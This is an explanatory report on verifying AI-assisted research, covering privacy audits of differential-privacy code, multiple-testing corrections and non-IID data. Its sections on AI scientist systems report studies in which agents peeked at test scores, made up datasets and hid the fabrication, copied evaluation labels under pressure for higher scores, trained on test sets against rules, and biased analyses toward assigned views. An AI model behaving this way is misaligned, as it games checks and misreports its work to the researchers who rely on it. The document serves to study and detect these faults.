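No one seems to have documented a false privacy guarantee in a paper written by AI yet. This is only weak evidence that such guarantees are sound, since few people appear to have checked them. The documented errors are in work by people, and AI has helped to find at least one of them. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) presents a counterexample, found by the AI system Algorithmist, to a published privacy proof for an algorithm that releases the union of people's sets of items.

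## What can running the code show about a privacy guarantee?

A privacy audit is an experiment on a running algorithm. An auditor adds a marked record to the data in some runs but not others, then guesses from the outputs alone which runs included it. The guarantee limits how well anyone can guess, so an auditor who exceeds the limit has shown that the guarantee is false, even if nobody has found the mistake in the proof or code.

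### From guesses to a bound on ε

Suppose the hospital from the last section claims ε = 1 for its noisy count of diabetes patients but adds only half the noise it should. An auditor who doesn't know this could proceed as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a dataset and a marked record, known as a canary. The true count is 100 without the canary and 101 with it.
2. Before each run, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include the canary.
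3. The auditor guesses "included" whenever the published count is above 101.
4. After many runs, the auditor works out how often they guessed "included" when the canary was there (the true-positive rate) and when it wasn't (the false-positive rate).

Counts above 101 are one set of possible outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them directly:

```
true-positive rate  ≤  e^ε × false-positive rate + δ
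```

The hospital's δ is 0, so ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. The auditor would guess "included" about 500 times in 1,000 runs with the canary and about 68 times in 1,000 runs without it. The ratio is 7.4 and its logarithm is 2, which is the true ε of the faulty code. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate that fit the data at 95% confidence, about 47% and 8.5%. These rates give a lower bound of 1.7 for ε, which refutes the claim that ε is 1.

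With 50 runs of each kind, the auditor might get counts of 25 and 3. The rates are nearly the same as before, but the bound drops to about 0.8 and the faulty code passes. The bound also depends on the guessing rule. If the threshold were 100.5 instead of 101, the bound would never get above 1.5, however many runs the auditor did.

An audit can't prove a guarantee, because a cleverer rule or a different dataset might have given a higher bound. Rare failures are also easy to miss. The last section described an algorithm that publishes one record in full, chosen at random from 10,000. A claimed δ of one in a million would be false, but an auditor who ran the algorithm 1,000 times with a canary would have only a 10% chance of seeing the canary in the output.

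### One run instead of thousands

Running an algorithm thousands of times takes little computing if it only produces a count, but a lot if it trains a large model. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski published a method that needs only one run. The auditor creates many canaries, say 200, tosses a coin for each, and runs the algorithm once with those that came up heads. The auditor then scores each canary by how strongly the output seems to reflect it, and guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, with the option of skipping the doubtful ones in between.

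Before the run, each canary is equally likely to be included or left out. If the guarantee holds with δ = 0, the output can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of scoring at least as well as they did if every guess had exactly that chance of being right. If δ is positive, they add a small allowance to the p-value. They reject the guarantee if the result is below 5%.

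The table ignores δ and shows how many guesses an auditor would need if every one of them were correct.

| Claimed ε | Highest permitted chance of a correct guess | Perfect guesses needed to reject at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 24 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8,932 |

The statistical power of an audit is its chance of rejecting a false guarantee. One-run audits tend to have less power because the number of guesses can't exceed the number of canaries, and the canaries can obscure each other in the one output they share. An auditor whose guesses are right 99% of the time, which would take an extraordinary attack, needs about 750 guesses for a 50% chance of refuting ε = 4.

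### A flaw in a published proof

The AI system Algorithmist has used both a counterexample and an audit against a published privacy guarantee. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes the system, which runs on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Some of its agents write proofs and code, while others review the proofs, the code and whether the two match. The agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Code 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

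Kulkarni gave Algorithmist a 2020 paper on private set union and asked for a better algorithm with a valid privacy proof, without hinting that the paper contained an error. The results took more than ten rounds of writing and review, and a single prompt did not reliably expose the error.

In set union, each user has a set of items, such as words they have typed. The aim is to publish as many words as possible without revealing whether any one person was in the data. In *Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), each user in turn adds weight to their own words. In the version with the flaw, the squares of the amounts a user adds can total at most 1. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise to every weight and publishes the words whose noisy weight is above a threshold.

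The amount of noise depends on how far one user can move the whole table of weights, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A user moves the table by at most 1 directly, but can also affect what later users do. Under a rule called ℓ1-descent, users raise the weights of all their words equally until one reaches a cutoff, then use what is left of their allowance on the others. The 2020 paper's Proposition 5.1 claims that these indirect effects never raise the distance above 1.

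Algorithmist's counterexample has three words, a, b and c, and a cutoff of 5. Its two datasets both contain two users with a and b, followed by five users with b and c, but one dataset begins with an extra user who has all three words. A user with three words normally adds 1/√3, or 0.577, to each word, and a user with two words adds 1/√2, or 0.707.

| After | Weights of a, b, c with the extra user | Weights without | Distance |
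|---|---|---|---|
| The extra user | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two users with a and b | 1.992, 1.992, 0.577 | 1.414, 1.414, 0 | 1 |
| Four users with b and c | 1.992, 4.820, 3.406 | 1.414, 4.243, 2.828 | 1 |
| The fifth user with b and c | 1.992, 5.000, 4.389 | 1.414, 4.950, 3.536 | 1.032 |

The problem arises when the last user contributes. With the extra user present, b is only 0.180 below the cutoff, so the last user adds 0.180 to b and √(1 − 0.180²), or 0.984, to c. Without the extra user, b has room for the usual 0.707, so the last user adds 0.707 to both b and c. The three differences now add up to less than before (1.48 instead of 1.73), but the sum of their squares is larger because more of the total is in c.

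The proof doesn't account for this because it treats one block of a matrix as if it were zero. The matrix records how a small change in each weight before a user's turn affects each weight afterwards. That block describes how a word near the cutoff changes what the other words receive. At the last user's turn in the example, the matrix can stretch a small difference by a factor of 1.016, but the proof requires a factor of at most 1.

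Other results in the 2020 paper still hold. A second rule, ℓ2-descent, has a separate geometric proof that doesn't use the matrix. Gopi and colleagues also have a version with Laplace noise, which limits the sum of the differences instead of the sum of their squares. Its proof relies on the fact that a new user never lowers any weight. But later work on extracting phrases from private text used ℓ1-descent, so its guarantees may need to be rechecked.

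### What people checked, and what the audit adds

Anyone with a calculator can verify the counterexample, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Kulkarni is an author of both papers and reports that the 2020 team acknowledges the flaw. Kulkarni "carefully reviewed and sanity-checked" the performance gains of Algorithmist's new privacy algorithm but advises caution about the exact numbers. The appendices contain the system's unaltered write-ups, and Kulkarni warns that some of their proofs may have bugs and some references may be wrong.

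The counterexample disproves Proposition 5.1 and leaves the privacy guarantee without a valid proof. It doesn't quite show that the guarantee is false, because the noise is only about 3% too small in this example and other steps of the proof may have slack. An audit could settle the matter. Kulkarni reports that Algorithmist ran one, using the one-run method, and that the implementation failed to meet its claimed guarantee.

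According to an appendix on a different problem, phrase extraction, a report in the code repository documents the flaw, but the appendices on set union don't give the audit's number of canaries, score or p-value. These figures matter because the violation in the counterexample is so small. If 3% too little noise raises ε from 1 to about 1.03, an ideal attacker would need more than 10,000 guesses to have a 50% chance of detecting the violation. The audit must therefore have used very many guesses, found data with a much larger violation, or detected a different fault in the code. Until someone reproduces the audit, the counterexample is much stronger evidence.

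### An audit with too little power

Algorithmist also designed an algorithm, AFP-DPNE, which publishes phrases that occur in many people's texts. It lowers the threshold for a longer phrase if the shorter phrases inside it were well above their own thresholds. On posts by 100,000 Reddit users at ε = 4, it published 68,498 phrases, compared with 37,161 for the earlier method. No user had written 8.7% of the phrases it published, compared with 0.6% for the earlier method.

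The system audited AFP-DPNE on 10,000 synthetic users with 200 canaries, pooling 300 guesses from three runs for each ε. The last column, which ignores δ, is calculated from the formula for one-run audits.

| Claimed ε | Correct guesses out of 300 | Correct guesses needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 233 |
| 4 | 160 | 299 |
| 8 | 160 | no score is high enough |

The algorithm passed all three tests, but at ε = 8 it could not have failed, because even 300 correct guesses out of 300 would have given a p-value of about 0.90. The actual scores, around 53%, were barely better than chance. A canary adds only about 0.1 to the weight of a phrase, while the threshold is about 13, so the output reveals almost nothing about any single canary. The low scores could mean that the algorithm leaks very little, or that an attacker who sees more than the final list would do far better.

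The system also tested a deliberately broken version with no noise, and the auditor guessed right 100 times out of 100. At ε = 4, an auditor can guess right at most about 98.2% of the time against a valid algorithm, and the chance of 100 correct guesses in a row at that rate is about 0.163. Allowing for δ raises the p-value to 0.168, far above 0.05, so the audit did not reject an algorithm with no privacy protection.

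Ignoring δ, refuting the claimed ε would have taken 166 correct guesses in a row. The control's 100 guesses seem to be only a third as many as the real tests had. With 300 guesses, all correct, its p-value would have been about 0.004. The 100 guesses would have refuted any claimed ε below about 3.5. Algorithmist's write-up recommends using 2,000 or more canaries, or getting access to the weights before the algorithm applies the threshold, and treats the audit as no substitute for a proof.

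A passed audit therefore means little without the number of guesses and the audit's result on a version known to be broken. The broken version should ideally have a realistic fault, such as half the required noise, because an audit that detects missing noise may still miss noise that is too weak.

Mathematics can expose some faults much more quickly than running the code, as another of Algorithmist's findings shows. Algorithmist considered a threshold of 5 for phrases that at least one user had written and 10 for all others. If only one user has written a certain phrase, the algorithm publishes it with probability 2.7% when that user is in the data and 0.004% when they are not. The first probability is 651 times the second. The Reddit test used ε = 4, which permits a factor of about 55, so the guarantee would fail. An auditor who ran the algorithm 1,000 times each way would see the phrase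 about 27 times with the user and probably never without. At 95% confidence, that would show only that ε is at least about 1.6, which is too low to reveal the failure.

### Recording and replaying a run

An auditor who can look inside the program doesn't have to infer everything from noisy outputs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, February 2026) describes a "grey-box" method that compares two runs step by step. It relies on the principle that private data should affect the rest of the program only through the functions that add noise.

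The tool runs the program on one dataset and records every call to a noise function, including its input, settings, output and the state of the random number generator. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random state, but makes each noise function return the output recorded in the first run. The rest of the program receives the same information as before, so it should behave the same way.

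If the program calls a different noise function, or a setting that should be public has changed, then private data has influenced an unprotected step. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function. In the team's example, a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1. With three records the input is 6, and with four it is 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so a single pair of runs proves the error without statistics.

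To catch miscounted budgets, the tool also runs each noise function many times on its two recorded inputs, estimates the privacy loss, and combines the losses into a total ε. The team found the budget error in the MOSTLY AI engine this way. Sampling one function at a time takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program.

The team audited 12 open-source libraries and counted 13 privacy violations. They include the errors in Private-PGM, MOSTLY AI and Opacus from the last section, and these:

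| Library | What the code did | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limited extreme values, then calculated the covariance from the original data | Sensitivity too low |
| Diffprivlib (linear regression) | Used only the lower end of a feature's range, so a range of 0 to 100 gave a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000 | Sensitivity too low |
| Diffprivlib (logistic regression) | Took the list of categories from the private data, so one person with a rare category could change it | Data-dependent setting |
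| dpmm | Took each column's range from the private data | Data-dependent setting |
| Synthcity | Chose a branch by looking up an exact score that should have stayed private | Data-dependent branch |
| Synthcity | Added no noise when one setting equalled the number of columns | Too little noise |

These bugs are evidence of how privacy software goes wrong in general. Cebere and colleagues do not attribute any of them to AI, so they don't show whether AI writes such software better or worse. The Private-PGM error apparently arose when someone moved an algorithm into the package, since the original research code had the correct sensitivity.

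The method can also find mistakes that don't put private data at risk. SmartNoise SQL used 1/δ in a formula that called for log(1/δ). For a δ of one in a million, that means 1,000,000 instead of about 14. The software then switched to a more conservative formula and overstated the privacy loss. Users got less accurate results or could run fewer queries, but no private data leaked.

Recording and replaying would probably have caught the set-union flaw too, if the tool had been given the datasets in Algorithmist's counterexample. It would have found inputs 1.032 apart where the code declared a limit of 1. But those datasets are hard to think of. The team's own tests used small random tables of about 200 records, edge cases such as huge values, and simple ways of adding, removing or replacing a record. Such tests are fast enough to run after every code change, but they might never bring a word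 to just below its cutoff at the right moment.

A clean result therefore applies only to the datasets and branches the tool tested. Developers have to mark by hand which settings should stay the same, and they can forget one. The total ε can be too high when noise functions work on separate groups of people, because the recording doesn't show that the groups are separate. The team stopped auditing each implementation at the first bug it found, so the 13 violations are not a full count.

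### What a proof, a vetted library and an audit cover

| Check | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | Every dataset and every output, for the algorithm as written | An error in the proof, or code that differs from the written algorithm |
| Library of vetted components | Sensitivity and noise in programs built entirely from those components | Code outside the library, or a guarantee for the wrong kind of neighbouring dataset |
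| Record and replay | The code around the noise functions, on the datasets tested | Faults that appear only with other data |
| Black-box audit | The whole program, whatever the cause of the fault | Small or rare violations, and leaks that the guessing rule doesn't exploit |

Only a proof covers every dataset, but proofs can be wrong, and peer reviewers missed the error in Proposition 5.1. A proof also stops applying if the code differs even slightly from the algorithm. An earlier version of AFP-DPNE's code sorted its thresholds into 50 groups to save time, which changed the probabilities by about 0.1%, too little for any audit of a practical size to detect. Algorithmist replaced the shortcut and wrote a proof that the final code has the same output probabilities as the written algorithm.

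Vetted libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics let programmers combine only approved operations, and they calculate the sensitivity automatically. Most of the bugs in the 12 libraries were in the code around the noise functions, and using a vetted library would prevent many of them. Some specialised programming languages verify the privacy proof before the program runs, but few people use them because they are hard to learn and a company would have to rewrite its existing software.

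If outsiders can't see the data or run the code, a company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show them that it ran the algorithm it described, without revealing the data. But the cryptographic proof will be valid even if that algorithm is ℓ1-descent with too little noise to meet its privacy guarantee.

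## How is a real result told from a statistical fluke?

A privacy auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a sound algorithm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will probably get at least one false alarm. An AI system that searches for a better drug or training method has the same problem on a larger scale, because it can try a hundred analyses in 15 minutes. To judge whether its best result is real, a reader needs to know how many analyses it tried and how it chose which one to report.

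### What luck produces in 100 tries

Suppose none of the candidates works. A test at the 5% level correctly finds no effect 95% of the time, so the probability that m independent tests all find no effect is 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100.

The best result also looks more impressive as the number of candidates grows. Statisticians measure a result's distance from zero in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result. About 1 chance result in 160 is more than 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the best of 100 useless candidates tends to be near that level. Reported by itself, that result would have a p-value of about 0.01.

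| Useless candidates tested | Chance of at least one false positive | Average best result, in standard errors | Bonferroni threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.5 | 0.0005 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each has a 0.05% chance of a false positive, and the chance that any of them gives a false positive can't exceed the sum, which is 5%. This holds even if the tests are related. But many real effects will miss such a strict threshold.

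A laboratory that screens many candidates can usually tolerate a few false leads, so it can limit the false discovery rate, which *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines as the expected proportion of false positives among reported discoveries. The standard method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. It finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, then accepts that result and every result before it.

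Suppose a system runs 20 tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni's method accepts only the smallest, because its threshold is 0.0025 for every test. Benjamini and Hochberg's method accepts the four smallest, because it compares the five p-values, in order, with limits of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125.

If the paper mentions only those five tests, readers who correct for five would accept four results with Bonferroni and all five with the other method. But if the system had run 200 tests, none of the five results would pass either correction. Both corrections are easy to apply, but they work only if readers know the true number of tests, which an AI-written paper may not give.

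Classical methods for limiting false discoveries assume that researchers know in advance how many hypotheses they will test, as *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) points out. But an AI agent may keep proposing hypotheses until someone stops it. "Online" methods handle this by setting the threshold for each new test as it arrives. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* builds one of these methods into the software that runs an AI system's tests, though the software doesn't count tests that the system runs outside it.

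### Traps for two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues set up a separate test for each of several ways in which Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 might make their own results look better than they were. Both systems are now old (The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini), but the tests would work on newer ones.

In the coloured-shapes task, a hidden rule might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The team wrote the rules, so it knew how hard each dataset was and what score a legitimate method could reach.

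The team first offered each system 20 datasets, ranging from easier to harder, and asked it to choose four. The datasets had random five-letter names that hid their difficulty, and their order changed in every run. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. The system was not choosing datasets to get flattering results, since the figure was still 79.6% when the team removed the best earlier scores from the prompt.

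The AI Scientist v2 did respond to those scores. The share of its chosen datasets that were in the easiest of five tiers rose from 18.0% without the scores, close to the 20% expected by chance, to 47.1% with them. Earlier scores were higher on easier datasets, so the system may have chosen datasets with high scores without trying to make its task easier. Either way, a reader would get an overly favourable picture. Only about a third of its research plans named any datasets.

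#### A ceiling on honest scores

The team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to catch leakage, the use of test answers during development. A method that has learned the rule perfectly will then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, because there is no way to predict which ones were flipped. A score well above that level means the answers leaked or someone changed the test.

Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71.0% where the ceiling was 70%, and the code showed that it had used only part of the data. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four runs where the ceiling was 80% or 70%. This was caused by the system's tendency to substitute smaller or made-up datasets, not by its looking at the test answers. The ceiling was still useful, though it was designed to catch a different fault.

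#### Two equally good measures

The systems could also have reported whichever measure of accuracy made them look better. The team defined two, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The team could lower either score more than the other by flipping the labels of some complex sequences in the test data.

When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour measure looked better. When the prompt listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure in the other three, where the shape measure looked better. Three runs are too few to show deliberate misuse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as its training loss.

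#### Swapping the test scores

The clearest fault appeared when the systems chose which experiment to develop or report. The team took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. It then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. The systems should ignore test scores at this stage, so the reversal should not change their choices. The table shows the choices over 200 trials.

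| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory: original → reversed | The AI Scientist v2: original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% → 20.5% | 8.0% → 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% → 11.0% | 7.5% → 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% → 15.0% | 2.5% → 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the weakest candidate about half the time when that candidate had the best test score, and never otherwise. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflated any published result. As a rough illustration, suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate and make independent errors. On a test of 10,000 examples, the best of them will score about half a point too high on average. On 1,000 examples, it will score about 1.7 points too high, and a gain of that size can be enough for a machine learning paper.

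### Newer agents

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) comes closest to a replication, as it includes versions of the coloured-shapes task. It tested seven models, among them GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three scenarios for each kind of misconduct. In the 21 runs for each kind, it found no use of test data during tuning, no selective reporting of measures, and one unsuitable choice of datasets. Zero cases in 21 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

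When a scenario's data file was empty or nearly so, the models still made up data and finished the report in 36 of 63 runs, and in 13 of these they hid the fabrication. The prompt had forbidden them to stop or report failure. Without that instruction, they made up data about as often (35 of 63 runs) but hid it only twice. Users can therefore get more honest reports by allowing the system to stop or report failure, but they will still have to read the reports closely.

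Newer agents do exploit the answers to an evaluation when a user pressures them for a better score. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) put a labelled evaluation file in the agent's workspace and had a simulated user ask for a higher score, for up to 30 rounds. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent used the labels as a shortcut, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. GPT-5.4 did so in 97% of its runs. In a smaller pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% accuracy on the visible examples every time, but only about 81% on hidden ones. Explicitly telling agents not to exploit the labels cut the rate of exploitation from 100% to 8.3% in the setting where the team tested it.

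Stronger agents tended to exploit the labels more, so the absence of peeking in 2025 is weak evidence that current systems don't peek. Rules against peeking don't always prevent it. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train small language models, forbids the use of test data and cancels an agent's gain if an AI judge detects it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that the developers of *PostTrainBench* still saw agents train on the test set.

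Even rare rule-breaking matters if people keep only the best result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Only ten of 312 runs broke the rules on data, but those ten included the seven highest scores.

### Why reuse sometimes does little harm

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an extreme case of a search that improved results only on the data used to guide it. A coding agent tried 34 methods of predicting an AI model's score on 107 tasks from the model's results on 32 of them, and could see how well each method worked on six models. The error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

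Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found much less of a problem. Claude agents tried each of eight machine-learning tasks up to several hundred times, seeing only a score after each attempt. Performance on hidden data kept pace with those scores throughout.

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Bertran and colleagues' evaluation sets contained at least 5,000 examples, against six models in the other search. If N possible methods are fixed in advance and each is tested on n examples, then with 95% confidence every measured accuracy is within this distance of the true one:

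```
√( ln(2N / 0.05) / (2n) )
```

With 5,000 test examples, the margin is 1.9 points for one method and 3.3 points for a thousand methods. With 100 examples, the margins are 14 and 23 points. The margin grows slowly as methods are added, so on a large test set it stays small even for many methods.

An agent that reacts to its scores is harder to analyse, because N has to include every method that different feedback could have led it to. Bertran and colleagues limited N by telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the best so far. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of feedback are possible, and the margin for 5,000 examples is 4.7 points. The agents did at least as well with this yes-or-no feedback as with exact scores, so withholding the scores seems to do very little harm.

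The team attributes the good results to the simplicity of the winning methods. Another agent could usually reproduce a winning method from a description of 32 to 64 tokens (a few dozen words at most), which leaves little room for details that only suit a particular test. This is reassuring for ordinary machine learning on large datasets, but less so for a clinical study with 80 patients.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

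Researchers can guard against flukes by preregistering a study, which means publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan, with a date, before they see the data. If the plan contains one test, the risk of a false positive is back at 5%. AI agents can preregister too. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a benchmark that requires agents to register a plan before they attempt a replication.

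The registration date of an analysis plan proves little if the data already existed. An agent could run a hundred analyses of a public dataset and register the best one as its plan. Researchers who use a language model to measure something, for example by having it sort texts into categories, can similarly reword the prompt until they get the answer they want, then register that prompt.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering an analysis in advance and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried out. The researchers tested the idea on peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and looked for prompts that made a model label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. On the next model, the false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases, and in a second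 task, on food diaries, it disappeared in 72.7%. More than a quarter of the false results survived in each task, presumably because models share some biases.

Researchers may also want the AI to learn from the data during the analysis. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk of false positives using randomized experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Eleven language models each had ten rounds to adjust the analysis for what had happened before treatment, and were shown the estimated effect every time. The result they chose to report was a false positive in 11.1% of cases. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 40% of the time, but these analyses were variations on a single comparison and tended to produce false positives together.

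The team's solution divides the data into batches and fixes the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes. The model can then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches, and every batch still counts towards the final estimate. This cut the false positive rate to 6.8%. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, had a rate of 7.5%, so searching can't explain all of the excess over 5%.

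### Fresh data and repeated runs

A test set that nobody opens until the end has the same effect as preregistration, provided the team uses it only once. If the result is disappointing and the team goes back to improve the method, the test set becomes validation data and the team needs a new test set. The safest arrangement is to keep the test data where the agent can't reach it, rather than just telling the agent not to look.

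Repeating the study on fresh data removes most flukes. Of 100 useless candidates, about five will pass a first test at the 5% level. If the laboratory tests those five again, an average of 0.25 will pass, and half of those passes will show an effect in the opposite direction from the first. Rerunning the same script on the same data doesn't help, because it reproduces the same fluke.

Real effects can fail to replicate too. If the true effect is just large enough for a typical study to give p = 0.05, a second study of the same size has only a 50% chance of reaching significance. The first estimate is also likely to be too high, since the laboratory chose to follow up the result because the estimate was high. The second study should therefore use a larger sample than the first estimate suggests is needed.

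Bertran and colleagues tried a form of replication that needs few resources. They tested it on agents that they had told to maximize the score at all costs and given direct access to the evaluation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than performance on hidden data. The team then gave a fresh agent the training data and a short description of each method, but no evaluation data. The fresh agent failed to match the score in all 38 cases, and in only six of the other 64. The original agents exploited the data blatantly, often by training on it, so this check might miss a subtler fault.

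To test a claim about the AI agent itself, researchers have to make the agent repeat the whole task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Runs of the same combination typically differed from their average by 0.0107, which is more than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

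A few runs were still enough to find a better program than a single run did, by picking whichever of three rule-abiding programs did best on the evaluation data. But on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. A result can be too large to be due to chance on one year's data and still be a poor predictor of the next year's results.

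### Placebo runs

In a placebo run, researchers give the system data that contain no effect and record what it finds. One way to do this is to shuffle the outcomes so that each patient gets another patient's result. If the system still reports a benefit, its search must have produced it. In machine learning, if a system scores well above 50% on a test with two equally common answers after the labels are shuffled, it probably had access to the answers.

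In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used shuffled data to study agents that had been given opinions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, telling some that they believed it does and others that they believed the opposite. They told all the agents to analyse the same survey rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one.

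The two groups started with nearly identical estimates, drifted apart, and then chose final analyses that widened the gap. Their final estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. On shuffled data, where there was no real effect to find, they still differed by 0.008. A referee would struggle to notice this from the reports. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and most of the human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they read.

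Placebo runs can also help when nobody knows how many analyses the system tried. Researchers repeat the entire search on, for example, 99 shuffled copies of the data. If three of them produce a result at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The comparison is fair however many analyses the system tried, because it had the same freedom on the shuffled copies. At the $1.68 per agent that Miao and colleagues paid, 99 runs would cost about $166. Repeating the search this many times would be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

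Comparing results from real and shuffled data is fair only if the agent behaves the same way on both. An agent that recognizes shuffled data may stop early or search harder. Shuffling individual records can also be wrong when the records aren't independent. A placebo run can rule out only one explanation, that the search produced the effect from noise. For example, if healthier patients were more likely to take a drug, the real data will show a strong association between the drug and better health, which will vanish when the data are shuffled, even if the drug is useless.

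### Reporting every attempt

If a system logs every analysis, readers can correct for how many were run or see how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Miao and colleagues measure this by having many AI agents analyse the same data. Their m-value is the share of those analyses that support the claim at least as strongly as the reported one does. When they applied it to the work of 42 groups of human researchers who had studied the immigration question, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%.

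A low m-value is a reason to question an analysis, but it doesn't prove cherry-picking. An expert may have chosen an unusual analysis because it was the right one, and agents built on the same model may all favour the same conventional choices. The m-value also doesn't replace the p-value, because every analysis of a small sample could show an effect that arose by chance.

A complete log also has to include easily forgotten attempts, such as crashed runs, abandoned projects and parallel work by other agents on the same question. Leaving these out understates the risk of a fluke, but counting each one separately overstates it when most are near-copies of one another, as the 11.1% in He and colleagues' experiment suggests. A laboratory's log also can't include attempts by outside researchers who tested the same question on the same public dataset and published nothing because they found nothing.

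## Do the results hold when the data are not independent?

The p-values and error margins in the last section assume IID data, meaning records drawn independently from the same distribution. Data are non-IID if they break either condition, and the two problems need different checks.

An analysis that treats dependent records, such as twenty scans of one patient or hourly heart rates, as separate evidence will look more certain than it should. Groups of records can also come from different distributions, for instance because hospitals use different scanners. A result can then hold for the hospitals in the data but be wrong for another hospital.

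Many datasets have both problems. An AI system can easily miss them, because a table with 1,000 rows looks much the same whether the rows come from 1,000 people or from 50.

### What a repeated record is worth

Statisticians describe dependence within a group by the intraclass correlation, ρ, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for repeated ratings. Here it runs from 0, if one patient's images are no more alike than images from different patients, to 1, if they are interchangeable. With m images per patient, dependence multiplies the variance of the overall average by the design effect:

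```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

This comes from the variance of the sum of 20 images from one patient, which has 20 terms for the images themselves and 20 × 19 = 380 terms for how each image varies with another. If each image has a variance of 1, the total is 20 when the images are independent, because the 380 terms are zero. With a correlation of 0.3, each of the 380 terms adds 0.3, so the total is 134, or 6.7 times as much.

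With that correlation, a study of 1,000 images from 50 patients has about as much information as 1,000/6.7, or 149, independent images. Its standard errors should be √6.7, or about 2.6, times as large. A result that seemed to be 3 standard errors from zero is then only about 1.2 away, and its p-value rises from 0.003 to about 0.25.

Taking more images of the same 50 patients hardly helps. If the correlation between images of the same patient is 0.3, any number of images from these patients is equivalent to at most 50/0.3, or about 167, independent images. Twenty more patients with 20 images each would add the equivalent of about 60 independent images.

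*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups in education research are between 0 and 0.20. But even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. With a correlation of 0.01, a hospital that contributes 1,000 patients has a design effect of 11.

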